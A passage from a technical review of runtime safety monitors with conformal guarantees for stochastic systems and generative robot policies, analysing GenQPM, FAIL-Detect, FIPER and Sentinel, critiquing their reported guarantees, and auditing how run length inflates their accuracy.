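| Anaesthesia, safe ranges | 83.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 88.0 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| Anaesthesia, one level falls below another | 95.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 91.3 | 0.450 | 0.194 |
| Two rooms, room 1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 90.2 | 0.331 | 0.317 |
| Two rooms, room 2 | 86.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 91.6 | 0.259 | 0.164 |
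| Eight rooms, room 1 | 67.6 | 31.1 | 1.3 | 89.9 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Two genes, gene 1 | 89.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 89.9 | 0.874 | 0.800 |

These are good results for random dynamics. A prediction takes microseconds on a graphics processor, but simulation took about 20 hours for the largest heating and gene systems, and training took up to 6 hours. On average, the predicted intervals were 34 per cent wider than the true ones. In the eight-room system, nearly a third of the predictions for room 1 were uncertain even though the width was almost right, because many of the true intervals end so close to zero that a tiny error changes the label.

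Wrong predictions are a low share of all states, but they can be a much larger share of the risky or unsafe ones. In the anaesthesia case with safe ranges, every wrong prediction labelled a risky or unsafe state as safe. If only 10 per cent of the states were risky or unsafe, the monitor would have labelled a quarter of those as safe.

That case is also the weakest in the table. Its intervals are 2.7 times as wide as the true ones but still miss the coverage target by two points. Correctly placed intervals of that width would contain nearly every run, so the network's intervals must have been much too wide in some states and too narrow or off-centre in others. The conformal correction barely changed them, increasing the average width from 0.1342 to 0.1349, because it can only add or subtract the same amount in every state.

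Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the monitor always met its guarantee, but the measured coverage of 88 per cent was below target. This doesn't disprove the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, since the test runs came from at most a few hundred states.

Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in a follow-up paper, *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*. On the heated tank, 99 per cent of predictions were correct, none were wrong, and the predicted intervals were only 6 per cent wider than the true ones.

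They also calculate how much coverage should vary from one calibration set to another. With the 200,000 calibration runs used for the eight rooms, coverage should lie between 89.8 and 90.2 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Measured coverage ranged from 88.5 per cent for room 5 to 99.4 per cent for room 2. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but every 50 runs share a starting state, so a mistake about one state affects all 50 scores. With 4,000 calibration states, though, this grouping alone is unlikely to explain room 2's excess of nine points. The calibration and test states may have come from different distributions.

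### Combining two requirements

A monitor is trained on the robustness values for one requirement, so it has to be retrained for another. Cairoli and colleagues therefore propose two ways to combine existing monitors when a system must meet two requirements. The robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller of the two values.

The less computationally intensive method takes the union of the two monitors' intervals and needs no new calibration. Cairoli and colleagues state a theorem that the union keeps the original coverage, but their proof is mistaken. They calculate the probability that at least one of the two robustness values lies in the union, but coverage requires the smaller one to lie there.

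Suppose, for example, that two rooms each get too cold in 10 per cent of runs, but never in the same run, and each room's interval covers only the runs in which that room stays warm. Each interval then has 90 per cent coverage. But one room or the other gets too cold in 20 per cent of runs, and in those runs the smaller robustness is outside both intervals, so their union has only 80 per cent coverage. In the 2022 experiments, the union's coverage ranged from 89.9 to 94.3 per cent, so this problem did not appear.

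The other method takes the smaller of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends, then recalibrates the resulting interval on the combined requirement. This method does have the stated guarantee. Its intervals were on average 10 per cent wider than the true ones, compared with 19 per cent for the union.

### Coverage at every state

The 2022 paper sets out to find an interval $I(s)$ for each state $s$ such that

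$$\Pr\big(\text{robustness} \in I(s) \mid \text{the current state is } s\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

This is conditional coverage, which a pilot would want because the pilot is in one particular state. The conformal correction guarantees coverage only on average over states. For example, an interval that covers 99 per cent of runs in nine states out of ten and 9 per cent in the tenth has 90 per cent coverage on average. The average also depends on how the designer samples the states. Cairoli and colleagues mention two options in their 2023 tutorial, sampling uniformly from a bounded region or in proportion to how often the running system visits each state.

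No correction can close this gap completely without assumptions about the distribution. Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani explain that when the states vary continuously, no such method can guarantee coverage at every state from a finite sample unless its intervals are infinitely long on average.

The reason is that the data can't rule out an exception. Imagine a second system that behaves like the first everywhere except in a tiny region around the current state, where the robustness is some extreme value. If the region is small enough, a sample of a few thousand states will almost certainly contain none from it, so the two systems produce the same data. A method with the guarantee has to include the extreme value in its interval for the second system, and therefore in its interval for the first, since the data are the same. Because the extreme value could be anything, no finite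 interval is long enough.

In the 2025 paper, Cairoli and colleagues accept this limit. They restate the original problem in terms of average coverage and test two ways to get closer to coverage at each state.

#### Separate thresholds for violations

One method calibrates the monitor separately on runs with positive and negative robustness, using one threshold for the part of the interval above zero and another for the part below. At a target of 90 per cent, the intervals cover at least 90 per cent of satisfying runs and at least 90 per cent of violating runs.

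This is the quantile version of calibrating on unsafe cases alone. If the interval contains a violating run's robustness, it must extend below zero. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the interval extends below zero is therefore guaranteed a false negative rate of at most 10 per cent, averaged over all violating runs.

#### Thresholds from similar states

The other way is to calculate a threshold for each new state from the calibration examples most similar to it, in this case the ten nearest. Choosing examples according to the new state breaks exchangeability, so the method searches for a stricter error rate that restores the average guarantee.

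Cairoli and colleagues call the result quasi-conditional coverage and describe it as holding in a neighbourhood of the current state. However, their formula gives coverage at the exact state, which the impossibility result rules out. The average guarantee is sound, but the evidence for better coverage in individual states comes from the experiments, where that coverage clustered more closely around 90 per cent.

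The search has to take place while the system runs, so the monitor is no longer just a single pass through a small network. The computation the search requires grows with the square of the number of calibration examples in a direct implementation, but only slightly faster than the number itself in a more efficient one.

#### What the corrections cost

The table shows the correct, uncertain and wrong predictions under each correction, in per cent:

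| Requirement | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, one level falls below another | 96.5, 0.0, 3.5 | 93.5, 6.5, 0.0 | 98.5, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Four rooms, room 2 | 96.0, 0.3, 3.8 | 72.8, 27.3, 0.0 | 96.8, 0.0, 3.3 |
| Four rooms, room 4 | 100, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 99.0, 0.0 | 100, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Four genes, gene 3 | 100, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 100, 0.0 | 100, 0.0, 0.0 |
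| Eight rooms, room 1 | 68.3, 31.8, 0.0 | 68.3, 31.8, 0.0 | 62.3, 25.0, 12.8 |

Separate thresholds removed the wrong predictions for the anaesthesia model and for room 2 of the four rooms, but the monitor then labelled many safe states risky. For gene 3, it labelled every state risky and gave infinitely long intervals. A finite threshold at 90 per cent requires at least nine violating runs, so the calibration set of about 100,000 runs must have contained eight or fewer. The guarantee on missed violations still held, but only because the monitor would have raised an alarm in every state.

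Using the ten nearest examples worked well in the anaesthesia case, where it cut the average interval width from 0.320 to 0.241, closer to the true width of 0.194. It did worse than the single threshold for room 1 of eight, where the monitor wrongly called 12.8 per cent of the states safe, compared with none under the single threshold, even though average coverage was 90.5 per cent. The researchers write that wrong predictions always stayed below 5 per cent, which is incorrect for this room. Similar examples are also harder to find when a state has many variables.

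Combining the two corrections, with separate thresholds calculated from nearby examples, gave the most balanced coverage. This method still requires enough violations near the current state.

### Agents with unknown velocities

The 2025 paper adds a system that the monitor observes only in part. Several simulated agents, one of them an adversary, move around a plane and must keep a safe distance from each other. The agents receive noisy observations, and their movements are partly random. The monitor receives their current positions but not their velocities or the landmarks they are heading for.

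With three agents, 69 per cent of predictions were correct, 27 per cent uncertain and 4 per cent wrong. With four agents, only 24 per cent were correct and 73.5 per cent were uncertain. The four-agent intervals had an average width of 0.394, compared with a true width of 0.110.

The true width is a strict standard here because the researchers computed it from runs that all start in the same full state, including velocities. Two agents a few metres apart may be about to collide or moving away from each other, and a monitor that receives only their positions has to cover both cases. Even a perfect monitor with these observations would return intervals wider than the true width and label more states risky. Several successive positions would reveal the velocities, as they did for the coupled oscillators in the 2021 tests.

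Cairoli and colleagues also had the monitor predict time robustness on this system, meaning the number of steps for which the verdict on the requirement stays the same. This helps show how much time is left to intervene. With three agents and one threshold, the monitor correctly labelled every state as safe. With separate thresholds, it labelled every state as risky because there were so few violations to calibrate on. The average width of the prediction intervals rose from 0.12 to 2.03, more than the whole scale from −1 to 1.

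### A separate interval for each kind of future

The interval from −3 to 15 metres at the junction is correct, but nearly all of it consists of values that never occur, and it doesn't show that the left turn is the dangerous one. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, designed a monitor called GenQPM for such cases. Their co-authors include Lindemann and Deshmukh, who had worked on the trajectory monitor described in the previous section.

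GenQPM divides the possible futures into modes, such as turning left, turning right and going straight, and returns an interval for each. For this it needs examples of whole futures, which it gets from a diffusion model, the kind of generative network also used to create images. Training starts with a recorded trajectory $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\varepsilon .$$

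The number $a_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ increases, so $x_k$ changes from the original trajectory to almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_k$, given $k$ and the trajectory's starting state. To generate a new future, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. Different noise samples produce different futures, so the model can generate both left turns and right turns from the same state instead of an average of the two.

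The monitor then works as follows:

1. From each calibration state, generate many futures and sort them into modes with a classifier.
2. For each mode, take the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of the robustness of its generated futures.
3. Compare these intervals with the real runs in the same mode, and compute a separate conformal threshold for each mode.
4. At runtime, generate futures from the current state, sort them, and return each mode's interval, corrected by that mode's threshold.

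At the junction, this would give a short interval around −3 metres for the left turn and another around 15 metres for the right. Each interval covers at least 90 per cent of the real runs in its mode, on average over starting states. If the requirement changes, an engineer only has to recalibrate, as with the trajectory monitor.

#### Experiments with several modes

The researchers tested GenQPM on a signal that settles at one of three levels, a car at a crossroads, and an agent that finds its way around obstacles in a room. They trained each diffusion model on 3,000 trajectories, which took about three minutes. For comparison, they used the same generated futures without sorting them into modes. The widths for GenQPM are the combined lengths of its intervals, without counting overlaps twice:

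| Requirement | Width, one interval | Width, GenQPM | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches the highest level | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Car doesn't turn right | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
| Car keeps its distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Both, and avoids a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Agent avoids obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

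Sorting the futures helped when the modes had clearly different robustness. For the signal, the single interval ran from about −15 to 5, while GenQPM's intervals showed that one of the three levels was safe and the other two were not. At the crossroads, GenQPM always identified the forbidden right turn. It did not help with the distance requirement, where all the modes were safe and their robustness values overlapped. There, the three separate corrections made the total width 18 per cent larger.

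The agent among obstacles rarely took two of its four routes. The diffusion model generated too few futures along those routes, and some intervals became infinitely long. The researchers suggest training the generator to produce each mode on request, which would give every mode the same number of examples. They write that GenQPM always met its coverage target in each mode, but several coverage figures in the table are below 90 per cent, and the lowest is 86.2 per cent.

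For these results, GenQPM used the exact rule that defines the modes. A neural classifier gave almost the same widths, but it had learned from trajectories labelled with that rule. If a learned classifier makes mistakes, the guarantee applies to the modes it assigns, which may not be the real ones. The tests also don't show whether GenQPM is better than the 2022 quantile network, because both methods compared used the same generator.

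#### Which mode will happen

An interval for each mode is enough when the monitored car chooses its own route, because its controller can rule out the dangerous turn. When someone else makes the choice, as with the vehicle by the runway, the pilot also needs to know how likely the dangerous mode is. GenQPM's intervals don't show this, since they would be the same whether half the vehicles at a junction turn left or only one in a hundred does.

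The share of generated futures with negative robustness is an estimate of that probability. If 300 of 1,000 futures have negative robustness, the estimated risk is 0.3. The conformal step doesn't check this estimate, which could be wrong if the generator produces realistic left turns far too often or too rarely. An engineer could correct the estimate with histogram binning on held-out runs, as with the output of a regression monitor, but Cairoli and colleagues didn't test this.

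### Is a learned simulator a model?

GenQPM simulates the system at runtime, which seems to conflict with the definition of a model-free monitor. Cairoli and colleagues write that it works "without requiring explicit model access", and nobody has to supply equations, states or transition probabilities. But they also call its diffusion model a surrogate model of the dynamics. GenQPM is model-free if "explicit model" means one that an engineer wrote down, but not if it means any program that can simulate the system.

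The comparison by Skurka and colleagues suggests the second reading. They count a hidden Markov model as a model even though they learned its probabilities from data. Their method learns how the system behaves, then calculates the risk from that. GenQPM follows the same two steps, so it is closer to their model-based monitors than to the regression monitor. The 2022 quantile network is model-free on either reading because it predicts the quantiles directly from the state, although its training data came from a simulator that the researchers could restart 50 times from the same state.

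An interval Markov model gives a cautious risk estimate if the engineer has listed the right states and the true probabilities lie within the intervals. GenQPM's coverage guarantee, by contrast, holds even if its diffusion model is inaccurate, because calibration compares the generated futures with real runs, but an inaccurate model leads to wide prediction intervals.

This protection is weaker when other agents are present. In the pedestrian test, a second generative model generated the pedestrian's movements, and the researchers propose recalibrating with such models whenever the car detects someone new. The robustness values in the calibration set then come partly from simulated pedestrians. If real pedestrians step into the road more often than the simulated ones, coverage can fall below the target.

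## Failure detectors for robots with random policies

GenQPM uses a generative model to simulate a system. Many recent robots also use one as their policy, the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The policy learns a distribution over movements from human demonstrations and draws the robot's next movements from it at random, so the robot can succeed in one attempt and fail in another when the scene is the same.

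This lets the monitor draw extra samples from the policy at any moment and measure how much they differ, which it could not do with the random driver. But there are few failures to learn from, and staging them is expensive, can damage the robot, and covers only the failures somebody thought of. Three recent detectors therefore set their alarm thresholds from successful runs alone, and none of them estimates the risk.

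### A score for unfamiliar scenes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, which looks mainly for unfamiliar observations. An observation $O$ is a long list of numbers that combines processed camera images with the robot's own state. The researchers compared several scores, and the most reliable was one they call logpZO. To train it, they take an observation from a demonstration, draw random noise $Z$ from a standard normal distribution, and mix the two:

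$$O_s = O + s\,(Z - O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

A network $f$ receives the mixture and $s$, and learns to predict $Z - O$. At runtime, a single pass through the network gives an estimate of the noise that corresponds to a new observation, and the score is its squared length:

$$\hat Z = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2 .$$

The score is better understood as the network's error, which is small on observations like those in the demonstrations and usually larger elsewhere. Xu and colleagues instead reason that $\hat Z$ resembles ordinary noise when the observation is familiar, so an unusually long $\hat Z$ is a warning. The one-step formula doesn't quite fit that explanation, because at $s = 0$ the mixture contains no noise and the input therefore gives no clue about $Z$. The best prediction is then the average noise minus $O$, and the average noise is zero, so a perfectly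 trained network would give every familiar observation a score of 0.

logpZO uses only observations, so a bad random movement affects its score only once the scene has changed. In a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, the score jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper, so the monitor detects the failure as it happens rather than predicting it.

### A threshold that changes during the run

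Normal scores rise and fall as a task proceeds, so Xu and colleagues use a different threshold at each step. They divide the successful calibration runs into two parts:

1. From the first part, they compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a scale $s_t$ for the normal spread.
2. For each run in the second part, they find the largest scaled deviation from the average over the whole run.
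3. They take the 95 per cent quantile $h$ of these largest deviations and set the threshold at $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

Suppose $h$ is 3. Early in the run, the average is 40 and the scale is 5, so the threshold is 55. When the gripper closes, the average is 60 and the scale is 10, so the threshold is 90. A score of 70 then triggers an alarm early in the run but not when the gripper closes.

As with the trajectory monitor of Lindemann and colleagues, each run contributes one number, and the guarantee covers the run as a whole:

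$$\Pr(\text{no alarm at any step} \mid \text{the run succeeds}) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

If 900 of 1,000 runs succeed and $\alpha$ is 0.05, on average at most 45 of the successful runs trigger a false alarm. The monitor may catch all 100 failures or none of them. The limit on false alarms holds only when new runs take place under the same conditions as the calibration runs.

### FAIL-Detect in simulation and on real robots

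The simulated tests used four tasks, each under normal conditions and with the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through. Moving the camera reduced the policy's success rate from 77 to 53 per cent on the hardest task, assembling a frame. On real hardware, two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. In some runs a person pulled the towel away, and others began with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour.

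Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. A monitor with no information scores 50 per cent. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on hardware. These averages use the best candidate score in each test, so they overstate the accuracy an engineer can expect when choosing a score beforehand. No score was best in every test, but logpZO was among the top three in 11 of the 16 simulated comparisons. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a competing method that samples 256 action sequences.

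On physical robots, thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions often failed in new ones. Most methods flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Their remedy was to recalibrate on successful runs from each new condition, which is possible only after the robot has succeeded there several times.

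The hardware calibration sets were also small. Several thresholds came from 12 to 18 runs, but a 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19.

### Harmless variety and real confusion

An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a test in which two simulated robots tried to close a box of an unfamiliar size and succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in all of the successful runs.

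Actions can also vary harmlessly. Suppose a robot can safely pass an obstacle on either side, and the monitor draws 32 plans from its policy. In the harmless case, half the plans go 20 centimetres to the left and half go 20 centimetres to the right. In the dangerous case, the plans are spread evenly over eight positions between those extremes, and many of them hit the obstacle. The variance is 400 square centimetres in the harmless case and about 130 in the dangerous one, so an alarm based on variance would be more likely to go off in the harmless case.

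Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy instead. They divide the space of possible positions into cells, count the share $p_c$ of sampled plans in each cell, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

For the obstacle, this gives 1 bit when the plans form two tight groups and 3 bits when they are spread over eight cells. The distance between the groups no longer matters. The monitor calculates this value separately for each future step of the plan and adds the results.

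Entropy is zero when every plan puts the object in the same wrong place, so it doesn't detect that failure. It can also be high in successful runs if the human demonstrators did the task in many different ways. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that this would raise the threshold and could hide failures.

### FIPER: two warnings before an alarm

FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, combines action entropy with a check for unfamiliar observations. The check uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ on observations unlike those used in training. Both networks receive observations encoded by the policy's own image encoder, which leaves out much of the irrelevant visual detail.

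FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It therefore raises no alarm when the policy confidently handles an unfamiliar scene or has many good options in a familiar one. However, it also misses failures in which the policy is confident, however unfamiliar the scene.

If each threshold limits false alarms to a rate $\delta$ over the whole run, so does the combination, because a false alarm requires both to be exceeded. Two of the three threshold types that Römer and colleagues tested have this guarantee. Their headline results use the third, which sets a limit for each step separately and ignores the number of steps. These are the averages over five tasks, three simulated and two real:

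| Threshold | Whole-run guarantee | Failures caught (%) | Successes without an alarm (%) | Time of alarm (% of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the average | Yes | 72 | 84 | 47 |
| Constant | Yes | 59 | 87 | 45 |
| Separate limit at each step | No | 91 | 65 | 30 |

Across tolerated false alarm rates from 1 to 10 per cent, the threshold without a guarantee gave false alarms on an average of 35 per cent of successful runs, and the thresholds with a guarantee did so on 13 to 16 per cent. These results don't contradict the theorem, because many test runs took place in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the familiarity check and to set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate ones. On the two real tasks they had only ten successful runs, which is enough to set a finite constant threshold with a guarantee at the 10 per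 cent rate but not at lower rates.

Even so, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy in the comparison, 78 per cent, against 69 per cent for logpZO. Entropy alone caught as many failures as FIPER but flagged 44 per cent of successes. Raising an alarm when either score was high, with a separate limit at each step, caught every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successes. Römer and colleagues accept that 78 per cent may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

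### Sentinel: changing plans and stalled tasks

Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares successive plans, which overlap because these policies plan further ahead than they act. The robot might plan sixteen movements, carry out eight and plan again, so two successive plans overlap for eight movements. Each time the robot plans, the monitor samples many plans and measures the statistical distance between the new set and the previous one over the overlap. If the plans fall into two tight groups, one going left and one going right, the distance is near zero as long as the proportions are the same in both sets. The distance is large when an erratic policy keeps changing its plans.

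A healthy policy can also produce a large distance when it settles on one side. Römer and colleagues blame this for the weak results of Sentinel's consistency score in their tests, where it caught 9 per cent of failures on a block-sorting task. However, they had replaced Sentinel's running total with a sliding window. In the original tests, which involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, the score's balanced accuracy was above 90 per cent.

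The consistency score can't detect a robot that is steadily doing the wrong thing or nothing at all, so Sentinel also sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, and asks whether the task is progressing. An answer took 14 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for an impending collision. In simulation, the consistency score alone caught 44 per cent of these failures, and the two together caught 93 per cent. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

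The dissertation lists several limits besides the lack of a guarantee on missed failures. The two kinds of failure may not cover everything that can go wrong. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. It also raises an alarm when either part does, so two parts that each allow 5 per cent false alarms could together allow 10 per cent, whereas FIPER's rule keeps the original limit.

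### Credit for waiting

Sentinel compares the sum of all distances since the start of a run with the final sums of successful runs. The sum can only grow, so a long run is more likely to trigger an alarm, whatever the robot is doing. Robot tests usually stop a run when it succeeds and let a failing one continue until time runs out, so failing runs tend to be longer. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that failure detection with running totals seems to depend mainly on the length of the run.

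Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much credit a monitor can earn this way. They built a clock that reads no sensor and whose score is simply the number of steps since the run began. Then they put it through FIPER's own calibration and alarm procedure, using the runs that Römer and colleagues had released. The table gives balanced accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column includes only runs still in progress at a quarter of the longest run's length, and only alarms raised by then:

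| Task | Clock, whole run | FIPER, whole run | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.000 | 0.969 | Too few successes left |

The clock equalled or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On the T-shaped block, every failed run lasted the full 38 steps and almost every successful run ended sooner, so a late alarm was nearly always right. In the first quarter, the clock gave the same output for every run still in progress, so it scored 0.5. FIPER's average on the four tasks that allow the comparison fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

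The clock's success does not mean that FIPER also detects failures by elapsed time. On the T-shaped block task, FIPER caught 98 per cent of failures and the clock caught all of them. The clock did better almost entirely because it raised false alarms on only 6 per cent of successes, compared with 56 per cent for FIPER. At the 95 per cent calibration level, only about a fifth of FIPER's correct alarms on this task came after the time by which nearly all the calibration successes had finished.

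#### Controls that expose the effect

An engineer can calculate how much duration could contribute without running any monitor. Let $F_S(t)$ and $F_F(t)$ be the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $t$. An alarm in every run that lasts beyond step $t$ has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\big(1 - F_F(t) + F_S(t)\big),$$

and the highest value over all steps is the most that any clock can achieve. In 21 of the 25 released sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined, this ceiling was at least 0.76. It was 0.99 for stacking blocks, where the calibrated clock never raised an alarm. Its threshold came from successful calibration runs, and such a threshold need not fall at the best step.

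To isolate the cause, the researchers recorded 816 new simulated runs of one fixed policy. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued to the time limit and 0.965 when the same runs stopped at success. As they note, this result is nearly inevitable when successful runs end before the limit, but it confirms that the stopping rule alone can make a useless monitor look excellent.

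Another control is to give less credit for later alarms. Römer and colleagues had introduced a measure that does this, giving a correct alarm after 30 per cent of the time limit 0.7 instead of 1. On this measure the clock scored below FIPER on all five tasks, but the difference was clear on only two. Li and colleagues also checked how using the test runs to choose FIPER's window and threshold type affected its score. When they chose these settings on one half of the runs and tested on the other, the time-weighted score fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 for folding a rope.

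#### What remains of early warning

Sentinel did no better in the audit. With Sentinel's own alarm rule, the clock had a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00, and neither the consistency score nor any vision-language model was reliably more accurate than the clock. In the first quarter of the T-shaped block runs, the consistency score's accuracy fell to between 0.49 and 0.63. In the real chair task, every successful run had ended by step 24, but GPT-4o's correct alarms came at step 38 on average. GPT-4o's instructions included the elapsed time and the time limit.

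Li and colleagues could not audit FAIL-Detect because Xu and colleagues released no runs, but its results probably contain the same effect. Successful runs of the nut task took 151 steps on average. Sentinel's consistency score, which Xu and colleagues tested for comparison, raised its alarms at step 352 on average, so failed runs must have lasted much longer than successful ones. If every failure outlasts every success, a clock that raises an alarm at the median length of a success catches all the failures and flags half the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent, about the same as FAIL-Detect's 76. FAIL-Detect's fastest scores raised their alarms before the average success had finished, and a clock could raise alarms that early only by flagging more successes.

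Balanced accuracy over whole runs is of little use for measuring early warning, because it counts an alarm on the last step as fully correct. A run that takes too long is a legitimate reason for concern, but an operator can detect it with a timer, so a monitor with cameras and neural networks should at least outperform a timer.

Li and colleagues did find that the images contain some information about failure beyond what elapsed time provides. Among runs still in progress at the halfway point, a simple image-based score ranked a failing run above a successful one 76 per cent of the time. But most of that information may be available without a camera. In a separate test on 1,248 runs, adding an image score to a monitor that already used the robot's position and past actions improved the same ranking measure by only 0.35 percentage points. This test doesn't show that images are useless to a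 monitor, because the image score was much simpler than FIPER and the policy's actions already reflect what its camera recorded.

Judging a monitor by its first-quarter accuracy is also harsh when the policy is random, because the robot may not yet have made the movement that causes the failure. On the sorting task, FIPER's balanced accuracy rose from 0.547 at a quarter of the longest run's length to 0.634 at half. An engineer with a simulator could estimate the risk of failure at the quarter point of each run by restarting it from there many times. These estimates would show the best accuracy any monitor could reach that early.
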